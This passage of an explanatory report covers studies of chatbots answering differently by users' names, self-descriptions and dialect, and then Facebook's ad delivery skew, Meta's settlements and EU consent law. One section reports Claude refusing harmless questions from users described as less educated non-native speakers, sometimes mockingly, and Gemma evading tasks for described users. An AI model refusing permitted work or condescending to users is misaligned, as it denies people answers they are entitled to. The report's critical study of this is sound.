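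Adding personal traits can also make real models less accurate for some groups. Adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnoea reduced its total error on 1,152 people from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error for women under 30 fell from 38.1% to 26.8%, but it rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. In four of the six medical datasets tested, the usual way of adding such traits violated one of the conditions for at least one group.

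One cause is that simple models add a fixed amount of risk for each trait. *Participatory Personalization in Classification* (Joren, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with 101 imaginary patients. All 25 young women and all 25 old men are ill, while all 24 old women and all 27 young men are healthy. A model that ignores age and sex calls everyone healthy and makes 50 errors. A model that adds risk for being female and for being old makes only 24 errors, but it wrongly calls every old woman ill. If patients could choose between the two models, the old women would choose the first and there would be no errors.

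Joren and colleagues therefore propose systems that tell people how much accuracy they can expect to gain by sharing a trait, then let them decide whether to share it. Anyone who declines gets predictions at least as accurate, on average, as a model built without the traits would give. This allows more informed consent than a memory setting does, because people know what they can expect in return for their data.

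The standard is harder to apply to chatbots because a cover letter, unlike a diagnosis, has no single correct version. Developers also can't easily train a second chatbot that has never learned anything about gender. Researchers instead change the information the chatbot has about the user and compare its answers.

### Swapping names in ChatGPT

Most research on algorithmic fairness concerns people a system assesses, such as job applicants. First-person fairness is fairness towards the person using the chatbot. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, by Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI (2024), studied it through users' names. At the time, ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15% of chats, and a name was the most common item in its memory.

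The researchers collected 1.1 million opening messages from paying users. They had OpenAI's models answer the messages as if the user had a name typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans, changing only the name. GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would be harmful stereotyping, without being told which answer had gone to whom. When the researchers did tell it, in an earlier version, it called almost any difference harmful, even after they swapped the labels.

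One user had asked for projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Chatbots vary their answers at random, so a woman will sometimes get the education answer and a man the engineering answer by chance. The researchers corrected for this by subtracting the opposite cases:

harmful-stereotype rate = share of pairs that fit the stereotype − share that reverse it

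Suppose a model gives the education answer to 60% of women and 40% of men. In a random pair of one woman and one man, only the woman gets that answer 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, which fits the stereotype, and only the man gets it 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, which reverses it. The rate is the difference, 20%. If both sexes got each answer half the time, the rate would be 25% − 25% = 0.

For gender, the rate on random chats was below 0.1% for every model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo. It was highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2% and the newer models stayed below 1%. The researchers found no significant difference in the accuracy or general quality of answers by gender or race. With GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from the user's standing instructions.

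After a model has learned to predict text, developers teach it to give helpful answers, a stage called post-training. Eloundou and colleagues compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, the last part of this stage, on tasks chosen because they showed bias. Rates of bias were roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning. For example, when asked "What is 44:4", the earlier version of GPT-4o mini told a user named Melissa about a ratio of adults to infants and a user named Anthony about genetic algorithms. The later version told both that 44 divided by 4 is 11.

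The gender results are more reliable than those for race. GPT-4o's judgements of gender stereotypes correlated strongly with those of human raters (0.86), but the correlation was 0.67 for comparisons of Black and White names and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The study measured the disparity between women and men but did not compare either group with users whose names ChatGPT didn't have, so it cannot show whether either would be better off if ChatGPT had no names. Because only the name changed, the study also could not detect any effect of how people write.

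### Users who describe themselves

A user's name gives a model less information than a description of the user. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions with and without a short biography of the user placed before them. This comes close to the first condition of Suriyakumar and colleagues. The set had 817 questions about common misconceptions and 1,000 from science exams.

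All three models answered the questions about misconceptions less accurately when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native speaker of English. On the science questions, Claude was clearly less accurate for less educated users, Llama's accuracy dropped less, and GPT-4's drop was too small to be significant. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers. The researchers call this pattern "targeted underperformance".

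The refusals came mainly from Claude, which declined to answer less educated foreign users almost 11% of the time, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. GPT-4 and Llama refused these users no more often than anyone else. Researchers who read the refusals found condescending or mocking language in 44% of Claude's replies to less educated users. In one reply, Claude wrote that a question's terminology "seems outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude had answered the same questions correctly for other users.

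The biographies partly explain the result. A language model wrote most of them, and the researchers acknowledge that the biographies are caricatures. Few people introduce themselves this way before asking a science question, but an assistant with memory can carry a similar description into every chat, so the experiment is more realistic than it seems.

Later studies of other models have had mixed results. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested how accurately two models predicted drug side effects for 25 kinds of user. Accuracy differed between groups in both models, but one of them, a medical version of Llama 3, was less accurate for people with postgraduate degrees and private insurance than for people with less education or unstable housing. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that newer families of models generally refuse fewer harmless requests, although newer versions of Google's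 Gemma refuse more. Refusals depended more on the model than on the persona in the prompt, but the persona's race, gender and religion still had an effect.

Chatbots that answer everyone may still use a different tone with different groups. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), neither GPT-4 nor Llama refused anyone because of age, gender or nationality. But the average sentiment score of GPT-4's answers was 0.74 for older men born in the United States and about 0.62 for younger men. Llama's answers were least positive for older immigrant women (0.55). A more positive answer is not necessarily a better one, so these scores alone do not show that anyone was worse off.

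*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) followed up the work of Poole-Dayan and colleagues by comparing the effects of stated identity and dialect. Haq and Saldías asked two small open models to complete about 2,200 sentences from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. The user either said he was a Black, White or Singaporean sales executive, or gave no description and wrote the instruction in African American, Singaporean or standard English. One of the models, Gemma 3 12B, failed to complete the sentence 7.5 percentage points more often for the stated Black user than for the stated White user. The gap almost disappeared when the users differed in dialect instead of stated identity. The other model, a version of Qwen3, never refused.

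Haq and Saldías attribute the gap to safety training that reacts to explicit mentions of race, but only 38 of Gemma's 1,743 failures were outright refusals. In the rest it evaded the task, for example by asking for the full prompt. It did this 630 times for the user described as Black, 848 times for the users described as White and Singaporean combined, and only 95 times for the user who wrote standard English and gave no description. Any description seems to have confused Gemma, most of all that of a Black user. The study represented each dialect with only one sentence, so a different sentence might have had a different effect.

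### Users who only write differently

Most people never tell a chatbot their race or education, but their writing may suggest it. Haq and Saldías cite a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which models such as GPT-4 described African Americans favourably when a prompt mentioned race openly but judged people harshly when only their dialect implied that they were African American.

More recent evidence confirms that models interpret dialects differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested how six models labelled the sentiment of posts in African American English and of their standard English translations. Depending on the model, the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, even after the researchers excluded posts whose label changed when they were translated and then translated back. The study didn't test chatbots' answers, but a chatbot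 that misreads a user's mood may well answer badly.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), Kearney, Binns and Gal studied the effect on advice using all 8,011 conversations in PRISM, a collection of real chats and survey answers. At the end of each conversation they added a question, worded the same for every user, about a salary, a medical symptom, a legal right, a government benefit or a politically charged fact. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered with a number or yes or no. A doctor had checked that the medical advice should not depend on the user's demographics.

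Both models recommended lower starting salaries to non-White users than to White users with the same qualifications, and lower salaries to older users. Llama 3 recommended higher salaries to women than to men. The largest average gap was just over $400, less than 1% of a $60,000 salary. The models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they qualified for benefits. They were less likely to recommend a doctor's visit to older people, and more likely to recommend one to most non-White groups than to White users. On legal questions, the two models tended to favour opposite groups.

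In some of the five areas, answers to more than half the questions differed significantly between Black and White users or between women and men. This sounds worse than it is because the researchers measured the probability that the model would answer yes, and a small shift in that probability could count as a difference without changing the most likely answer. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, and uncertain answers are the easiest to shift.

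The cause of the differences is also unclear. Some users may have stated their identity during the conversation, and different groups may have talked about different subjects. Nearly all the Black participants came from Africa, so their results may reflect region as well as race. Kearney and colleagues did not try to separate these explanations, because they wanted to know how much advice varies in real conversations.

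People who write English less fluently face a related problem. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, took real Chinese-language requests for help with writing and had a language model translate them into English at different levels of fluency. They rated each translation from 1 to 4 on aspects such as vocabulary, grammar and spelling, then gave 34 open models a sample of 5,000 translations. Another model graded the answers out of 5, using an accurate translation of the original request as a guide.

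A one-point improvement in one aspect of the request raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points, compared with about 0.21 points for a tenfold increase in model size. The models did not copy users' spelling mistakes into their answers, but poorly organised requests with limited vocabulary tended to get answers with the same weaknesses. This matters most to people who use a chatbot because they find it hard to write good English.

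These results could occur even if the model never guessed that the user was foreign. One of the most important aspects of a request was its content, meaning how relevant and well developed the ideas were, and anyone would answer a vague request poorly. Better grammar made little difference, and was even linked to slightly worse answers when Zhou and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings. The remedy may therefore be for the chatbot to ask what the user means, rather than ignore who the user is.

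Studies with real users are rarer. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) tested AI agents on retail tasks with speakers of standard and African American English. The agents succeeded more often for standard English speakers aged 55 and over than for those aged 18 to 34.

### Newer models in August 2026

Many of the models in these studies are old or small. In August 2026, a blogger informally tested three much more capable ones, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. All three still produced stereotypes when asked to invent characters. Surgeons and engineers were usually men and nurses were usually women. In stories, a character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000. But when users with these names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for both.

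The blogger then wrote two conversations that hinted at social class. One user mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same question about salary. Afterwards, Gemini estimated that the first user earned $800,000 to $1 million and the second about $85,000. Yet it had advised them to ask for about $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of about 2%. Claude showed a similar pattern, and GPT-5.6 declined to estimate an income but cited the same clues. Medical advice was also consistent across names, with the models telling users to seek medical attention in all 40 responses about chest symptoms.

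Recommendations for books and travel did change. A book request with a greeting, an emoji and exclamation marks led to more romance, while a blunt request led to more science fiction and thrillers. When asked, the models classified the first user as probably a woman. Users who seemed female also got travel suggestions that emphasised safety and wellness, while users who seemed male got more about surfing and nightlife.

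The blogger suspects that post-training has taught these models to use stereotypes when that would look like personalisation but not when it would look like discrimination. That fits what OpenAI found about post-training in 2024, but the evidence is thin, with few prompts and responses and a salary result that rests on one pair of invented users. The blogger asked the models to estimate the incomes only after they had given their advice, so they may not have made any estimate before then. An emoji may also suggest a cheerful book whatever the reader's gender.

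The blogger had also steered three small open models by changing their activations. Making them represent the user as richer raised the salaries they recommended by 141%. This confirms that a model's internal picture of the user can affect its advice. But researchers can push a model much further than an ordinary conversation would, so the 141% can't be compared directly with Gemini's 2%.

### When adaptation becomes stereotyping

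Eloundou and colleagues give arguments for and against a chatbot ignoring what a user's name suggests about their demographics. Names are an unreliable guide to demographics, but adapting to likely traits might serve the average user better in some settings. One of their models was more likely to recommend Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names, which would please some of them and irritate others.

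The standard of Suriyakumar and colleagues is enough to judge the clearest cases. If a chatbot answers a science question correctly for an anonymous user but incorrectly for someone described as having left school early, the description has made the service worse for that person. A simpler explanation of the same correct answer could help them. Salary advice can fail the second condition, because a user who gets a lower figure would do better by claiming to belong to another group.

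Matters of taste are more difficult. Suppose that 60 of every 100 people who write with emojis prefer romance and 40 prefer science fiction. A chatbot that recommends romance to all of them will please 60. One that ignores the emojis and recommends each genre half the time will please about 50. The group does better on average with the first chatbot, so that chatbot passes the test. But it never recommends a book that the 40 science fiction readers want, while the second chatbot would please about half of them. Suriyakumar and colleagues describe their conditions as minimal requirements that flag harm, and a standard for groups cannot protect people who are unlike the rest of their group. Asking users which book they last enjoyed would serve both kinds of reader better than guessing from an emoji.

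Whether users can notice a mistake also matters. Someone who gets an unwanted romance can ask for something else, but a user whose recommended salary is $400 too low can't tell, because they never see what the chatbot would have told another person. The case for ignoring guessed traits is therefore strongest on questions of money, health, law and fact, unless the trait is relevant and the user has confirmed it.

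Companies can't check for disparities without some information about their users' traits. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that medical developers should collect data on race to measure how well a model works for each group, even if the model doesn't use race to make predictions, and should tell patients whether the data are used for measurement or prediction. Chatbot companies can run checks without asking every user about their traits. OpenAI's study used invented names, and the PRISM participants had volunteered their details.

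## How Facebook delivers housing and job advertisements

Personalised advertising can also treat groups unequally, and people are unlikely to notice because they don't know which advertisements they weren't shown. This matters most for housing, jobs and credit, where US law prohibits discrimination in advertising.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an advertisement, for example all adults in North Carolina. This is called targeting. Facebook then chooses which of those people see it, which is called delivery. Public criticism at first focused on targeting, after ProPublica reporters showed in 2016 that they could buy housing advertisements that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". In a 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode, but these limits did not apply to delivery.

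### The auction

Whenever Facebook has room to show someone an advertisement, it holds an automatic auction among the advertisers who have targeted that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that decides the winner:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is Facebook's prediction, based on its user model, of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. Most advertisers set only a budget and let Facebook choose the bids.

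Suppose an employer bids $2 per click on a job advertisement, and Facebook predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. If every advertisement has the same quality score, showing this one to a man is worth $2 × 0.03 = 6 cents, and showing it to a woman is worth 4 cents. A rival that offers 5 cents per showing for everybody will outbid the employer for all the women and none of the men, so no women will see the job, even though they were predicted to be two-thirds as likely as men to click. Real predictions and bids vary from person to person, so real audiences are mixed, but the auction can still turn a modest difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the advertisement.

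Rivals' bids can also skew who sees an advertisement. If an employer's advertisement is worth 6 cents for everyone, but rivals offer 5 cents for men and 7 cents for women, only men will see it. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) tested this by running one advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of its viewers at very low budgets and less than 45% at high budgets, probably because women cost more to reach and a low-budget campaign loses the auctions for them. An employer with little money could therefore exclude women without intending to.

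### Identical targeting, different audiences

Ali and colleagues spent more than $8,500 on hundreds of advertisements to test whether an advertisement's content also affects who sees it. Within each experiment, the advertisements ran at the same time with the same target audience, budget and bidding strategy. Competition from other advertisers therefore affected them all equally, and any difference between their audiences had to come from how Facebook treated their content.

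Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw an advertisement, but not their race. The researchers inferred race from location, using North Carolina's public voter records, which list each voter's race and address. They uploaded a list of about 900,000 white voters from the Wilmington and Raleigh–Durham areas and about 890,000 Black voters from other parts of the state. Because Facebook reports where viewers are, the researchers could count a viewer in Raleigh as white and one in Charlotte as Black. About 10% of viewers were outside the chosen areas and could not be classified this way.

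The main experiment advertised 11 kinds of job. Each job had five versions of its advertisement, with photographs showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody. The audience for the lumberjack advertisements was more than 90% male and more than 70% white, and the audience for the janitor advertisements was more than 65% female and more than 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, 85% of the people who saw an advertisement for supermarket cashiers were women, and 75% of those who saw one for taxi drivers were Black.

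The audiences for housing advertisements differed by race but hardly at all by gender. The estimated share of white viewers ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. The researchers ran each advertisement twice, swapping which areas supplied the white voters and which supplied the Black voters, because people in Charlotte might want different homes from people in Raleigh.

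The picture had the largest effect. An advertisement that linked to a bodybuilding site reached about as many men as women when it had no picture, but its audience was more than 75% male when it showed a bodybuilder. When the researchers swapped the pictures in running advertisements for bodybuilding and cosmetics, the audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed.

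This suggested that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically rather than waiting to see who clicked. To check, the researchers made photographs 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square while software could still detect the image. They targeted the ads at all American adults. The invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects reached an audience about 60% male, compared with about 45% for those with stereotypically female subjects. The visible versions produced almost the same results. Viewers can't have reacted differently to identical white squares, so the difference must have come from Facebook's software.

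The study covers only the researchers' own advertisements, and other advertisements for lumberjacks may reach different people. Not every skew is harmful. An advertisement for country albums reached an audience that was 80% white, and one for hip-hop albums reached an audience that was 13% white, which may be roughly what the viewers wanted. Job advertisements are different because people who don't see them can miss the opportunity. If Facebook infers that someone has no interest in working at a lumber yard, neither that person nor the employer learns of the inference.

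### Whether qualifications explain the skew

Facebook could reply that more men than women are qualified to be lumberjacks. This would be a serious defence, because US employment law lets advertisers favour people who have the qualifications a job requires. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested this defence by advertising pairs of real vacancies that required similar qualifications but came from employers or industries with different shares of women.

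| Job | Fewer women | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50% of drivers) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

Delivering pizza for Domino's and groceries for Instacart probably requires similar qualifications, so if Facebook shows the Instacart job to a larger share of women, qualifications can't be the reason. The study ran each pair of job ads on three audiences, for nine comparisons. On Facebook, all nine showed a statistically significant difference that matched the gender makeup of the existing workforce. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine was significant, and only barely.

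They judged significance with this formula:

*Z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*s*(1 − *s*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂))

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the shares of women among those who saw each of the two advertisements, *s* is the share for both together, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of showings. A difference is significant if *Z* is above 1.96. If women make up 50% of one audience and 45% of the other, *Z* is 2.24 with 1,000 showings each but only 1.42 with 400 each. LinkedIn showed the sales advertisements only about 350 to 520 times each. It also concealed the location of roughly a third or more of viewers, and the researchers needed location to infer gender. LinkedIn may therefore have a small skew that the study missed. Facebook's skew for the same jobs was far too large to be chance, with *Z* at 11 or more.

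In these tests, the researchers had asked both companies to find people likely to respond. When they instead asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible, the gap shrank but was still statistically significant in at least two of the three comparisons for each job. The advertiser's choice of goal therefore explains only part of the skew.

The study does not rule out that Facebook's predictions were accurate. Women may be more likely than men to click on an advertisement for Instacart. But being more likely to click doesn't make someone more qualified for the job, and Imana and colleagues argue that the law may forbid a platform to act on such a preference, even if doing so gets more clicks.

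### Why removing gender does not remove the skew

Removing gender from the prediction model is not enough to prevent an advertisement from reaching mostly one gender. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women follow pages about cars, and the model predicts that 3.5% of these followers will click on a certain job advertisement, compared with 1.5% of everyone else. At $2 per click, showing the advertisement is worth 7 cents for each follower and 3 cents for each other person. It therefore outbids a rival offering 5 cents only for the followers, and reaches 600 men and 200 women, an audience that is 75% male.

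Following car pages is a proxy for gender here. Removing that data would help little, because many other habits also indicate gender, as podcast choices did in Spotify's recommender. If rivals pay more to reach women, men will see a cheap advertisement more often than women do, even when the predictions contain no information about gender.

Restricting advertisers doesn't solve the problem either. Imana and colleagues cite an audit that found demographic bias persisted in Special Ad Audiences, a Facebook tool for finding new people to advertise to, despite the 2019 settlement. Ali and colleagues warn that limits on targeting may give Facebook's delivery system more influence. If employers can't narrow their audience, they will choose a broad one, and Facebook's predictions will determine who in it sees the job.

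### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, under the Fair Housing Act, and a court approved a settlement within a week. Under the terms set out in the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta stopped using Special Ad Audiences for housing and agreed not to offer housing advertisers any targeting options that directly describe protected traits. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed. It also had to correct its ad delivery, and built the Variance Reduction System to do so.

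The system first works out who could have seen an advertisement. This eligible audience contains everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The system calculates each group's share of all the advertisements shown to these people, then compares it with the group's share of the showings of this particular advertisement. Gender comes from users' profiles. Meta doesn't ask for race, so it estimates this from surnames and postcodes. The gap between the two sets of shares is what the settlement calls variance:

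variance = ½ × (|*e*₁ − *d*₁| + |*e*₂ − *d*₂| + …)

Here *e* is a group's share for the eligible audience and *d* is its share for the advertisement. Suppose the eligible shares are 60% white, 15% Black, 15% Hispanic and 10% other, while the advertisement's are 50%, 30%, 12% and 8%. The differences are 10, 15, 3 and 2 points. They add up to 30, and the variance is half of that, or 15%. Meta would have to move 15% of the showings between groups to close the gap.

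The system closes the gap by changing bids. In the first auction example, the employer lost every woman's slot because its advertisement was worth 4 cents and the rival offered 5. If the system multiplied the employer's bid by 1.3 for those users, the value would rise to 5.2 cents and the employer would win. The part that adjusts the bids receives an embedding of the user and the latest measurement of variance, but not any individual's gender or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid would reduce the gap. This can work only because the embedding contains proxies for gender and race, which also help to cause the skew.

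Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets in January 2023. The table shows what percentage of housing advertisements must stay within each limit in each four-month period.

| Size of campaign | Gender variance up to 10% | Gender variance up to 5% | Race variance up to 10% | Race variance up to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 showings | 90.2% | 78.3% | 80.1% | 56.8% |
| At least 1,000 showings | 91.7% | 84.5% | 81.0% | 61.0% |

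When it announced the targets in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the U.S. Department of Justice predicted that the system would substantially reduce the gaps. Meta also chose to apply the system to job and credit advertisements, which the settlement didn't require.

To check whether Meta meets the targets, the consulting firm Guidehouse examines how Meta samples the eligible audience, estimates race and calculates variance. Meta pays the firm and supplies the data. Guidehouse has no access to Meta's internal systems or to information about what advertisers pay, so it can find errors in the calculations much more easily than errors in the underlying data.

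### What an independent audit found

Imana and colleagues (2025) tested the system from outside Meta. They ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. In each pair, they labelled one as a housing advertisement so that Meta would apply the system to it. Each advertisement cost $20 and ran for a day.

The system did reduce the racial gap. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. Gender needed less correction, because variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases. However, the researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them by averaging the results of the advertisements that used the system. This makes the system look more effective than it is, because those advertisements will tend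 to be close to their own average.

The results for jobs and credit don't depend on that estimate. When the researchers labelled the hair advertisement as housing, 43% to 44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as a job or credit advertisement, the figure was 55% to 60%, not much below the 60% to 65% without the system. Meta's voluntary version therefore seems much weaker than the version the settlement requires, although this test used only one advertisement.

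Across all the pairs, the correction also reduced the number of people an advertisement reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching each person by about 12%. In four of six comparisons with the hair advertisement, both groups saw it less. Philosophers call this levelling down, which means making outcomes more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off.

Some of the weaknesses are in the settlement itself. Its targets count how often an advertisement is shown rather than how many people see it. If Meta showed a job once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the split would count as equal. The targets also give a campaign with 1,000 showings the same weight as one with a million. Using data on political advertisements, the researchers calculated that Meta could leave the largest 19% of campaigns uncorrected and still meet a target of 81%, even though those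 campaigns accounted for 79% of all showings. They have no evidence that Meta does this, but the published targets wouldn't reveal it.

A much simpler method did better than Meta's system in the researchers' tests. They divided the $20 budget equally among white men, white women, Black men and Black women and ran a separate campaign for each. This generally reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Employers can't easily do this because Facebook no longer lets job advertisers target by gender, but Meta could do it for them using the estimates of race it already makes. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, so the researchers offer the method only as proof that fairness need not cost so much, not as a finished solution.

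### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

On 18 February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an equality body, found that Meta had indirectly discriminated by gender when it showed job advertisements to Dutch Facebook users. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage, whether or not anyone intended it. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, worked with the campaign organisation Global Witness to bring the case.

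Global Witness had run test advertisements in the Netherlands, France, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and South Africa. Facebook showed vacancies for mechanics mostly to men and vacancies for preschool teachers mostly to women. The Dutch institute ruled that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm to prevent this, as Dotto (2025) reports in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. It also found that Meta had failed to show that its algorithm did not discriminate, according to the American broadcaster KVIA. That finding matters because Meta can inspect the predictions behind an advertisement's delivery, while outsiders can only measure who sees it.

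France's Defender of Rights, an independent watchdog, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025, in a case brought by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It found that Facebook's system treated users differently because of their gender, which amounted to indirect discrimination. Kumararajah writes in *Facebook's job ads ruling opens a new era of accountability* that Meta had three months to outline corrective measures. Meta rejected the ruling in early November (Reuters, *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*, 2025).

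### The lawsuit over college advertisements

The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights group, extended the argument to education in a US lawsuit filed in February 2025. Its *ERC v. Meta Complaint* (2025) accuses Meta of disproportionately steering advertisements for for-profit colleges to Black users and those for public universities to white users. The Center says this stigmatises Black users and denies them valuable information. It also says Meta collects ethnicity information from the website of the ACT, a college entrance exam. An earlier audit by Imana, Korolova and Heidemann found evidence of racial bias in the delivery of education advertisements. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* describes the suit as the first to challenge Meta over discrimination in education advertising, and one of the few to concern only how advertisements are delivered.

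Meta asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the Center had not identified specific consumers who could have sued, and had shown neither intentional discrimination nor an unjustified effect on Black users. It also relied on Section 230, a US law that protects websites from liability for what other people publish on them. Facebook had made a related argument in an earlier lawsuit, where it called advertisers "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". Ali and colleagues consider that claim misleading because their experiments show that Facebook helps decide who sees an advertisement.

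Judge Yvonne Williams rejected all of Meta's arguments in July 2025. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* explains that Section 230 covers only harms that originate in other people's content. The Center objects to Meta's choice of who sees the colleges' advertisements, not to what the advertisements say, and that choice is Meta's own conduct. The judge also allowed a consumer protection claim alleging that Meta misleads users by saying it selects advertisements for their relevance when it selects them partly by race.

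At this stage of a case, a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so the Center still has to prove that the steering happens. But if other courts read Section 230 the same way, platforms will find it harder to blame advertisers for the results of the platforms' own delivery systems.

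## Consent to personalised advertising in the European Union

The Dutch and French rulings concerned who sees an advertisement. EU law also regulates an earlier step, whether a company may use someone's personal data to choose the advertisement. Under the GDPR, every use of personal data needs at least one of six legal bases. Meta has relied on three of them: necessity for a contract with the person, a legitimate interest that the person's own interests do not outweigh, and the person's consent.

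The legal basis a company relies on determines what users can refuse. They can withhold consent or withdraw it later, and they can object to a use of their data based on legitimate interest. If the use really is necessary for the contract, they can avoid it only by giving up the service.

### Contract and legitimate interest

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, Meta stopped relying on consent for behavioural advertising, which is chosen using a record of what a person does. It argued that personalised advertisements were part of the service it had promised users in its terms. The privacy group noyb, led by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems, filed complaints the day the regulation took effect.

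Ireland's data protection authority, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, was at first inclined to accept the contract argument. The other national authorities overruled it in December 2022, and the Irish authority fined Meta €390 million. According to the law firm William Fry, it gave Meta three months to comply, and Meta switched to legitimate interest in April 2023.

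That lasted only a few months. In July 2023 the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered both justifications in case C-252/21. The case arose from a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority that Facebook was abusing its dominant position by combining data from different platforms. The authority thought users had not really consented, because they had to accept the terms to use the leading social network (Fortune, 2023).

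Under the court's test, a contract justifies a use of data only if that use is "objectively indispensable" to something the contract exists to provide. An online shop may use a customer's address because it can't deliver a parcel without it, but it doesn't need to know which other websites the customer visits. The court accepted that personalised content may be useful to Facebook's users, but the contract did not require it because Facebook could offer them an equivalent social network without it.

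A company can rely on legitimate interest only if its interest is lawful, it needs the data to pursue that interest, and the person's interests and rights do not override it. Marketing can meet the first condition, but Meta failed the third. It collected potentially unlimited data about what people did on and off Facebook, which could make them feel that it was watching their private lives continuously. The court said users could not reasonably expect this without being asked, even though Facebook was free. According to IAPP's *CJEU rules competition authorities can determine GDPR infringements*, Meta "cannot justify, as a legitimate interest," personalised advertising without the user's consent.

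People disagreed at once about how far the ruling went. The group noyb said in *European Court of Justice declares Meta's GDPR approach illegal* (2023) that advertising now required freely given consent. Truth on the Market's *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* (2023) called early reports of the judgment "somewhat confused", including reports that Facebook must now ask for consent. Both sides can cite the judgment, because its formal answer only lists the conditions for relying on legitimate interest, while the court said in its reasoning that Facebook's advertising fails them. A company that used far less data to choose advertisements might still meet them.

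### Consent or a monthly fee

Meta began relying on consent in November 2023, but users who refused had to pay for an advertisement-free subscription. It cost €9.99 a month on the web and €12.99 on a phone.

Meta could cite the judgment, in which the court had said that people who refuse unnecessary uses of their data must be able to keep using the service, through an equivalent alternative offered "if necessary for an appropriate fee". Many European newspapers already gave readers a similar choice, and a service that earns less from people who refuse tracking has to make up the lost revenue. Privacy groups replied that consent isn't freely given if refusing costs more than €100 a year, and that people with little money would be the least able to refuse. In April 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said that in most cases large platforms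 would be unable to obtain valid consent by offering only a choice between tracking and a fee, and that they should consider a free version with less intrusive advertising.

The Digital Markets Act (DMA), a law for the largest platforms, addresses the same problem more directly. *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) describes the German case as a direct inspiration for it. Under the DMA, a platform that wants to combine users' personal data across its services must get their consent, and must offer those who refuse a less personalised but equivalent version. In April 2025 the European Commission found that the choice Meta had offered between March and November 2024 broke this rule because neither option was such a version, and fined the company €200 million. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, compared the order to a multibillion-dollar tariff.

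Meta had by then cut its prices and added a free version with "less personalised" advertisements. These still use some personal data, such as age, location and what the person views in the current session. The Commission announced in December 2025 that Meta would present the choice again from January 2026. Users can now agree to share all their data and see fully personalised advertisements, or share less and see advertisements with more limited personalisation.

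| Period | Meta's justification | What ended it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 to April 2023 | Contract | Regulators decided that the service did not require personalised advertising |
| April to November 2023 | Legitimate interest | The CJEU decided that users' interests outweighed Meta's |
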